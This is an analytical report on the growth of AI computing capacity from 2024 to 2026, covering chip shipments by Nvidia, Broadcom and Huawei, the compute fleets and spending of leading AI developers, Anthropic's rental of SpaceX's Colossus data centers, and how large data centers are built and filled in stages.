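Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter ending in July 2026. If Rubin spreads the way Blackwell did, the data for late 2026 and 2027 should show another spurt of growth.

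Growth in the world's total computing capacity is likely to slow in any case. Emberson's figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards that rate, because recent sales make up most of the total.

### Broadcom's doubling

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while the chip company Broadcom does much of the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026), Broadcom shipped TPUs with a total capacity of 2 million H100e in the three months to August 2, 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Most of this growth came from a 65% rise in the number of chips, to roughly 800,000. The average chip was therefore about 21% faster.

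Broadcom's shipments doubled in a quarter, a sharp jump for one designer but not a step change, which would require three times the level predicted by the global trend. At that trend of 2.5× a year, shipments would have grown 26% in the quarter, so Broadcom's were 1.6 times the predicted level. Even a second consecutive doubling would have brought them to only about 2.5 times.

The jump also looks bigger because of its starting point. Google's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were already 976,000 H100e, almost the same as Broadcom's about half a year later, just before the doubling. The 2 million H100e is only about 20% above the 2.5× trend if measured from the end of 2025. Broadcom's financial quarters differ from calendar quarters, so the periods don't line up exactly, but most of the doubling looks like a catch-up after a flat stretch.

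Broadcom's doubling would be hard to spot in the world total. If global sales stayed on trend after 2025, they were around 6 million H100e in the quarter before the doubling. Broadcom's extra million would have raised that by about a sixth, which is less than the growth the trend predicts for an ordinary quarter. The other designers would have needed to grow only modestly to keep the total on trend.

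Broadcom's shipments may also understate how much TPU capacity Google added. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, acknowledged that the company was losing part of the TPU work as Google turned to more suppliers, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026).

Tan has also said that Broadcom could ship considerably more than it forecasts. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company held its forecast down because supplies were limited and customers might not have sites ready for the chips. Quarterly shipments therefore depend partly on how fast other companies can build.

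### Do designers scale alike?

Nvidia and Google each release a new or upgraded chip about once a year. Both have added fast 4-bit arithmetic. They are also linking more chips into larger systems, as AMD is now doing with Helios.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon also depend on the same suppliers. They all need processor silicon from TSMC, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that packaging and HBM, not processor silicon, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, HBM has grown from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63%.

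These shared limits help explain why total computing power can grow more smoothly than each company's does. When memory is scarce, a designer that secures more leaves less for its competitors, so a jump at one company is partly offset by slower growth at the others. The limits also make the companies' similar growth weaker evidence, because four companies that compete for the same parts will tend to grow together even if their strategies have little in common.

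Designers can partly work around a memory shortage by changing the chip. Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of the GB300 with the same 288 gigabytes of memory. But it needs a newer, faster kind of memory, and a model too big for the GB300's memory still will not fit on one Rubin chip.

Nvidia's computing power more than doubled over 2025 while its number of chips stayed flat, whereas Broadcom's doubled in 2026 mostly because it shipped more chips. These are different periods, and one quarter is weak evidence of Google's longer-term pattern. Still, a forecast that assumed the same mix of chip volume and speed for both companies would have been wrong for at least one of them.

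Nvidia sells to a wide range of buyers, so a single order rarely matters much, while Broadcom makes custom chips for a handful of companies under very large contracts. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records an agreement to give Anthropic access to another 5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing from 2027, a commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, and a first order from Meta for 1 gigawatt, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027. A delay at one of these customers could hold back Broadcom's shipments for several quarters, with little effect on Nvidia's.

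The claim that designers scale alike is least accurate for Chinese companies. US export controls bar Huawei from using TSMC and restrict Chinese access to advanced memory and chipmaking equipment. Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose processes are less advanced. Huawei's 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 were about 3% of the five designers' total.

Chinese developers have had trouble buying Nvidia's chips. In October 2023, the US government banned sales to China of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20 until the government stopped those sales in April 2025. In early 2025, the H20 delivered less than a fifth as much performance per dollar as the GB200. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with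 72% to the United States.

The growth of Chinese designers is harder to measure. Epoch AI takes its Huawei figures directly from outside analysts and bases its Cambricon figures on the company's annual report. Neither company publishes the quarterly breakdowns that make Nvidia's sales fairly easy to follow, so a sudden jump in Chinese production could take months to appear in the data.

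## How fast the leading developers' compute has grown

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Its growth is the best documented because OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years. The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) below comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| End of | Power | Fleet (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
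|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Most of the rise in OpenAI's compute came from power. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had 9.5 times as much power and got about 1.8 times as much compute from each watt, for a total increase of about 17 times. The gain per watt came partly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a data center full of Blackwell GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with 690 for one full of H100s. OpenAI mostly rents its compute on contracts that last several years, so older chips stay in its fleet and lower its average compute per watt.

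OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, which matters most for the earliest one. The reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so power grew somewhere between 7-fold and 13-fold over the two years. The range for growth during 2025 is much narrower, between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold.

OpenAI's fleet grew only somewhat faster in 2025 than in 2024, 4.5-fold compared with 3.7-fold. If the 2024 rate had continued, OpenAI would have had 1.45 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. It actually had about 1.2 times that many.

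Not all of this compute was available for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and serving users, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. The compute OpenAI could use for research and training therefore grew more slowly than its total compute.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI has also estimated the chip fleets of the four other leading developers. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, it tries to leave out the chips that their parent companies use for advertising and other business.

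| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× | – |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× | 1 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× | 3 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× | 5 |
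| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× | 9 |

(Epoch AI has published slightly different figures in different places: 384,000 and 386,000 for OpenAI in 2024, and 615,000 and 635,000 for SpaceXAI in 2025.)

The last column converts each gap into time, assuming that fleets grow fourfold a year. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which is a lead of about nine months (log 2.8 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.75 years). SpaceXAI, in fifth place, therefore had roughly as much compute as OpenAI had the previous spring. The gap between first and fifth place widened during 2025 from a factor of 2.1, or about six months, to 2.8.

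The order at the top is uncertain. DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI, since DeepMind's interval runs up to 2.55 million H100e. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and it thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

The five growth rates look similar, but those for DeepMind and Meta depend heavily on guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that about 3.4 million were running. Half of those served Google's cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run its Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the other half. Together, that is 46% of the H100e that were running, or 1.58 million. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that the AI lab had about half of the company's running chips, plus some rented capacity.

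Epoch AI assumed somewhat smaller shares for both labs in 2024. If the shares had stayed constant, DeepMind's compute would have grown 3.6-fold, like Google's running fleet as a whole, and the part of Meta's own chips used by its AI lab would have grown 3.1-fold. These rates mostly reflect how fast Google and Meta were installing chips, and are weak evidence of how much of its compute either company gave its AI lab.

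The estimate that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold is uncertain for a different reason. Epoch AI calculated the 2024 figure from Anthropic's cloud bills and the 2025 figure from its power capacity. For OpenAI in 2024, cloud bills gave an estimate about a third higher than power capacity did. If the same is true of Anthropic, it had closer to 160,000 H100e in 2024, and its compute then grew about 7.5-fold. Even so, its 2025 compute would be only 1.9 times the level predicted by a fourfold trend. On these estimates, all five developers expanded incrementally in 2025.

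### What the developers spend

Spending data for Anthropic are more recent because the company published its accounts in a prospectus ahead of its stock-market listing. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about 4× a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's has grown 3× a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
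|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $18.8 billion in nine months |
| OpenAI | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports, and the $50 billion figure comes from court testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will spend about $29 billion in 2026. That would be 57% of what OpenAI plans to spend, up from 42% in 2025. If Anthropic grew 4× a year and OpenAI 3×, Anthropic would catch up about three years after 2025.

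Anthropic's quarterly spending almost tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the third quarter at $9.863 billion.

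This seems to have been more than people expected in the spring. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend a total of nearly $65 billion in 2026. If $50 billion of that was OpenAI's, Anthropic's share was about $15 billion, and Anthropic had spent more than that by September. Still, the surge wasn't a step change. Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $32 billion if its spending had grown 4× a year from the 2025 level.

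Anthropic's computing also grew less than the surge in spending suggests, because the company paid higher prices for it. About $5.0 billion of the third quarter's spending went to short-term commitments, and Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

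Anthropic didn't say how much more, but Google's deal with SpaceX gives some indication. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, roughly three times the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumes for the multi-year contracts Meta signed in 2025.

If Anthropic's short-term compute also cost three times the multi-year price, the $5.0 billion it spent on that compute bought as much as $1.7 billion would have under long contracts. At long-contract prices, the whole quarter's compute would have cost about $6.5 billion. That is 17% more than Anthropic spent in the second quarter, while its actual bill rose 77%. Computing probably grew by more than 17%, since some of the second quarter's compute was also expensive. But a fleet that grows fourfold a year grows 41% a quarter, so the jump in spending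 doesn't necessarily mean the fleet was growing faster than before.

Contracts for future years are even less reliable as a measure of compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of Anthropic's total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized rate. Cape Fear Advisors notes that around $214 billion of the commitments are subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, so some of that capacity may never exist.

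### Similar growth, different routes

The leading developers' compute has grown at similar rates, as far as anyone can measure, but they get their chips in quite different ways.

As of 2026, OpenAI's main compute suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. In 2025, almost all the chips OpenAI used were Nvidia's. The growth of its compute therefore depends on Nvidia's production and on how quickly other companies can build data centers.

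Anthropic rents Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. Around 700,000 of them, equal to 470,000 H100e, were at one campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Forlini writes that Anthropic spent years on software that assigns work to different types of chip. A developer without such software would find it harder to take whatever capacity is available.

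Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and manage data centers for its use, though it will still lease them. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

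Google's own TPUs made up about three quarters of its fleet at the end of 2025. DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, and Epoch AI thinks an H100e probably costs it less than $1 an hour, so it can get more compute than OpenAI for the same money. Google could also increase DeepMind's compute by almost half without adding chips if it raised DeepMind's share of its running fleet from 46% to 67%, the top of Epoch AI's range.

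Meta started with its own fleet, about a fifth of it AMD chips, and has begun renting additional compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceXAI's parent company built a large fleet and then rented part of it to SpaceXAI's competitors.

These differences matter more when chips are scarce or idle than in an average year. A cloud company can keep scarce chips for itself, and Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs." But when chips are idle, a tenant can expand in weeks.

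### How Anthropic rented a rival's data center

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data center in Memphis. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e, and Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* puts its power at more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic soon extended the deal to part of the newer Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

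SpaceX may have been willing to rent Colossus 1 to a competitor because the site was hard to combine with its other data centers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble connecting them because of network delays and mismatched chips. Colossus 1 can still be useful on its own.

Colossus 1 by itself had very different effects on the two fleets and on the world's supply:

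| | Before (H100e) | After (H100e) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fleet | about 1.4 million | about 1.7 million | +20% |
| SpaceXAI's fleet | about 1.4 million | about 1.1 million | −20% |
| World supply | more than 20 million | the same | none |

The starting figure for Anthropic is rough. It is Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 plus the 200,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks Amazon installed in Indiana in the first half of 2026, and it excludes any other compute Anthropic gained in those months.

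Renting Colossus 1 abruptly increased Anthropic's fleet by 20%, but a fleet growing fourfold a year adds that much in only about seven weeks. Anthropic's Indiana campus is larger than Colossus 1. The rental mainly saved time, because Anthropic got a finished data center with its chips already running and didn't have to wait for construction.

The deal added no chips to the world's supply, so a total of the developers' fleets should count Colossus 1 only once, under Anthropic rather than SpaceXAI. The amount of computing done worldwide may still have risen. SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

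The rental's maximum value then rose to $84.5 billion by late September and $120.5 billion by the end of October. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. At the price Google is paying SpaceX, $3.1 billion a month would rent around 940,000 H100e. Anthropic would have to add about 3.6 million H100e to quadruple its fleet during 2026, so the SpaceX deals could supply roughly a quarter of the increase.

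Anthropic could also lose this capacity quickly. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the last of the capacity could be gone by the end of May. Developers that own their chips don't face this risk, but forecasts that treat rented capacity as permanent may be too high.

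### Fleets at the end of 2026

None of the five developers has published its capacity for the end of 2026, so the most recent figures are forecasts and partial counts.

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. For OpenAI, that means adding 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts. If the new capacity is as efficient as a data center full of GB200s, OpenAI's fleet would be 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, 3.2 to 3.9 times its size a year earlier. OpenAI's plan to triple its spending is consistent with this growth if it also gets more computing for each dollar.

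The forecasts for Anthropic disagree more. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, describes an April memo in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have only 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The same conversion gives 3.1 to 4.3 million H100e for OpenAI's estimate and 5.5 to 6.8 million for the outside forecasts. OpenAI was describing a competitor, and it wrote the memo before the SpaceX deals, so its estimate is probably too low. But Anthropic still spends much less than OpenAI and pays higher prices for part of its compute, so it is doubtful that the two fleets are the same size.

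SpaceXAI may have ended the year with less compute than it started with. Epoch AI recently estimated that Colossus 1 and 2 together have about 1.8 million H100e, more than three times as much as a year earlier. If Anthropic has around 940,000 of those and Google 280,000, fewer than 600,000 are left. The startup Reflection AI takes a little more, for which it pays $150 million a month, as Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. That would leave SpaceXAI with roughly half a million H100e at these sites, compared with 554,000 at the end of 2025.

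That estimate depends on all the tenants paying about the same price, and it leaves out the 660,000 chips SpaceX planned to add by the end of the year. If many of those are already running, SpaceXAI's own fleet has grown after all. Either way, the size of a company's data centers is no longer a good guide to how much compute its AI developers can use.

Less is known about how fast DeepMind's and Meta's compute has grown. Google said it expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, nearly the same share as in 2025, so DeepMind's compute has probably grown about as fast as Google's total. Meta began receiving rented capacity in 2026, in addition to the compute it owns.

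OpenAI's plans imply that its power capacity will grow more slowly later on. It expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5× a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The memo also mentions a plan for 30 gigawatts by 2030, which would require growth of only about 1.7× a year from 2025.

### Z.ai and the limits on Chinese developers

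Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, has finished building a data center designed for about a gigawatt and equipped only with Chinese chips. Part of it was already operating in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center* (2026). Its designed capacity is more than half the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The data center's actual computing power is much lower than 1 gigawatt suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* points out that Chinese chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, and that China can build a gigawatt data center much faster than it can produce the chips to fill one. The news also rests on a single unnamed source, who told Bloomberg that Z.ai has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each but didn't name the chip supplier. Z.ai's earlier training runs suggest that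 the supplier is Huawei.

Huawei's sales give a rough estimate of how large Z.ai's fleet could be. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, and its fourth-quarter output equaled 132,000 H100e. Unless shipments fell during the year, the average Huawei chip was equivalent to at most about 0.65 H100e. Five clusters of 10,000 such chips would then total at most about 33,000 H100e, a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

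Z.ai may have larger clusters than that, or more of them. But even if it had bought every chip Huawei made in a year at the late-2025 pace, it would have had about 530,000 H100e, less than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had around 3.7 million by July 2026 if its compute kept growing fourfold a year. With all those Huawei chips, Z.ai would still have been about 17 months behind OpenAI, and it was probably much further behind.

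Z.ai has fewer ways to get compute than the American developers. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which cut off its legal access to Nvidia's chips. It also has much less money. In the summer of 2026 it was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, while Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

Z.ai's compute could nevertheless grow more abruptly than theirs. A new gigawatt of capacity is a fraction of a year's expansion for OpenAI, but filling this one site could multiply Z.ai's fleet several times over. Whether that could happen within a few months depends on chip production. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, was already running its most advanced stable process at more than 93% of capacity, and Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory. Z.ai's rival Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions in July, after launching its Kimi K3 model,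 to save its compute for existing customers.

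## How large data centers are built and filled in stages

Epoch AI estimates that a developer can build a gigawatt data center in about two years. The first chips usually start running long before construction ends. Most large sites have several buildings, and the owner fills the first with chips while crews finish the rest.

### From bare land to working chips

Companies choose data center sites mainly for their access to power. Distance from users matters little, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Many of the largest American sites are therefore in the South and Midwest, where gas is plentiful and permits are easier to get.

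A data center can take power from the grid, its own power plant or both. The wait for a large grid connection is long, so at least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building program with Oracle and SoftBank, will generate their own power from natural gas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), such choices probably save time but make the sites more expensive.

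Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, got its power in stages. A 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two of the eight buildings. Crusoe, the company building the site, ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, and it finished 360 megawatts of on-site generation in January 2026, according to the research firm Cleanview. A second substation, for one gigawatt, looked complete in satellite images in July 2026.

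Meanwhile, crews lay foundations, put up steel frames and roofs, and install the cooling. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and fans alone can't remove that much heat. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs Amazon's own chips and cools them with outside air instead of chillers.

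In the last stage, workers install and test the racks and network cables. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this work after the roof is finished, or longer if the power or cooling isn't ready. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the first building was probably full by late September. It holds about 50,000 chips, or roughly 700 racks, so workers had to install seven or eight racks a day for three months.

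Companies don't all mean the same thing by "operational." Crusoe announced that Abilene's two-building first phase was live on September 30, 2025. Satellite images from that week show trucks and construction equipment still around the second building, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates that building's opening to late December.

### Five sites, building by building

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five of the largest sites, in H100e.

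| Site | Land clearing began | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 | Late November 2026 | Next stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | 278,000 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million | 1.82 million in early 2027 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | 255,000 | 509,000 | 1.02 million | – |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | 471,000 | 686,000 | 818,000 | 1.75 million in March 2028 |
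| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | 0 | 446,000 | 446,000 | 889,000 in February 2027, 4.53 million in May 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.84 million by the end of 2028, 5.24 million by the end of 2029 |

Abilene is the easiest to follow because its eight buildings are nearly identical. Each has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 127,000 H100 equivalents, and cost around $3.9 billion including chips. One building was running in September 2025, two by December, four by May 2026 and six by September. Oracle confirmed on an earnings call that six were running. The November 1 date for the last two is an estimate based on how long an earlier building took.

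SpaceXAI has expanded Colossus 2 in larger steps. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the satellite images to the company's stock-market filing, which describes a first cluster of 110,000 chips, a second of the same size, and then at least 220,000 more. The second and third stages, in April and June 2026, each doubled the site's capacity. The first chips were running less than eight months after land clearing began, compared with 16 months at Abilene. This may be partly because SpaceXAI started with an existing building.

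Amazon opened the first 18 buildings at New Carlisle in four groups between June 2025 and October 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives a single date, March 2028, for another 14, but Amazon will probably open some of them earlier. If all 14 open then, the site will not grow for 17 months and will then more than double.

### Planned dates and actual ones

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five sites would each reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, but all five missed their dates.

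| Site | Forecast | Reached 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 (borderline) | not by late November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | not by late November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | about November 2026 |

The dates in the last column are based on Epoch AI's estimates of IT power plus its usual allowance for cooling and other overheads, which is 20% for Amazon and 40% for most other owners, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A different allowance could move some of the dates. Prometheus's miss is also partly due to a change in which buildings Epoch AI counted. Its *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the analysts removed several that they no longer believed were for AI.

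The three sites that reached a gigawatt were two to four months late, a short delay for projects of this size. Colossus 2 took only about 16 months from land clearing to a gigawatt, while New Carlisle took 25 and Abilene 29. Crusoe had planned on two years for Abilene.

Companies can present their schedules optimistically. Microsoft said in September 2025 that Fairwater Wisconsin would come online in early 2026, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Details $7 Billion Future of Wisconsin AI Data Center* (2025). The first building began operating in mid-April. In June, Microsoft announced that the data center was fully operational "ahead of schedule," according to w.media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026), and called it the world's most powerful supercomputer. Colossus 2 had about 2.5 times as much computing power by then, though Microsoft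 may have meant a single connected cluster rather than a whole site.

The later stages of Fairwater Wisconsin have slipped further. Epoch AI originally forecast that Microsoft would finish the site by September 2027, but now forecasts May 2028 in *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, because Microsoft replaced its design for the northern part of the site with a new one for nine buildings.

Hyperion's schedule has slipped the most. In early November 2026, Epoch AI expected the data center to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, forecasts 2.84 million by the end of 2028.

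SpaceXAI's plan to add 660,000 chips by the end of 2026 also appears to be behind schedule. If they are all Blackwell Ultra chips, they would add about 1.7 million H100e, but Colossus 2 gained only about 360,000 H100e between June and late November. Some of the new chips may be going to other sites, or may not run until the company finishes a 1.2-gigawatt power plant, which Morales says it is building to bring its systems fully online.

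### Is any of these sites a step change?

Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest data center at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth of leading supercomputers up to 2025. New sites can be compared with this trend, including Colossus 2. Epoch AI fitted the trend to data up to early June 2026, just before Colossus 2's biggest jump, so the jump did not affect the trend and can be fairly compared with it.

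| Site | Date | Capacity (H100e) | Trend for the largest site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 | 260,000 | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 1.11 million | 830,000 | 1.3 |
| Abilene | November 2026 | 1.02 million | 1.3 million | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2 | Late November 2026 | 1.48 million | 1.4 million | 1.0 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 (projected) | 4.53 million | 8 million | 0.6 |
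| Hyperion | End of 2028 (projected) | 2.84 million | 17 million | 0.2 |

None of these data centers comes close to three times the trend. To reach that level, Colossus 2 would have needed about 2.5 million H100e in June 2026. The record has risen fairly smoothly because several companies keep overtaking one another. Between February and June 2026, it passed from Prometheus to New Carlisle, back to Prometheus and then to Colossus 2.

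Building in stages also helps keep growth closer to the trend. If all eight of Abilene's buildings had opened with the first one, in September 2025, the site would have been at 2.8 times the trend, just short of a step change.

The last two rows suggest that the record will grow more slowly from now on. The trend is based on less than two years of data, so extending it to the end of 2028 is risky. But even if the record grew only 2.5-fold a year from Colossus 2's present capacity, it would reach about 10 million H100e by then, and Hyperion would have less than a third of that.

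Another site could get closer to the trend. In June, Epoch AI projected that a campus the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, or 0.8 times the trend. But the campus seems to be behind schedule. Epoch AI expected it to have its first 990,000 H100e by mid-November 2026, and at the end of that month it wasn't among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000.

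### Why companies build in stages

The longest delays come from waiting for power. At Hyperion, three of the nine buildings were complete in September 2026, and their cooling was nearly finished. But Epoch AI doesn't count on any capacity before the end of 2028, when the local utility expects to finish two gas plants next to the campus. The second stage depends on a third plant in 2029. Meta might find temporary power for some buildings sooner, as SpaceXAI did when it installed gas turbines just across the state border from Colossus 2. Even so, more than two years could pass between finishing a building and using it, compared with the usual five months.

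Cases where chips were the holdup are harder to find. SpaceXAI's clusters of 110,000 chips match the cooling and power the company had installed by each date, though they also look like large deliveries. Abilene's last four buildings had roofs in July 2026 and two were in use by September, so neither of those two could have stood ready without chips for long. Broadcom has said that customers' sites might not be ready for its chips. However, satellite images would mostly not show a chip shortage, so shortages may have caused some delays that outsiders blame on construction.

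Staging makes a site easier to pay for. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. An owner can put off about two thirds of the spending on each building until it is nearly ready, and by then the earlier buildings are bringing in rent. But financing doesn't seem to have been what held sites back in 2026. Epoch AI concluded in August, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to a summary on its *AI data centers* page. Meta has arranged $27 billion of off-balance-sheet funding for Hyperion, according to The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. The article's $200 billion figure is far higher than Epoch AI's estimate of $78 billion, probably because it covers a much larger campus than the nine buildings now under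 construction.

Financing could soon matter more. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

A company that builds in stages can stop early if it doesn't need the rest. OpenAI seemed to do this in March 2026, when it and Oracle gave up tentative plans to lease a large expansion at Abilene, though OpenAI said it would use the capacity at other locations. Its main agreement with Oracle, for 4.5 gigawatts, remained on track. Other companies wanted the Abilene space. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and began courting Meta as a tenant, so that the expansion would use Nvidia's chips rather than AMD's, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Microsoft eventually took the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

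Demand looked just as strong in August, when Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion to lease the first of three planned buildings at a campus in West Virginia. Google and Microsoft had also been in talks for that lease (Capelouto, 2026, *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*). With rivals competing for each building, fear of excess capacity can't be the main reason sites opened slowly in 2026, although leasing only one of the three buildings limits Anthropic's risk.

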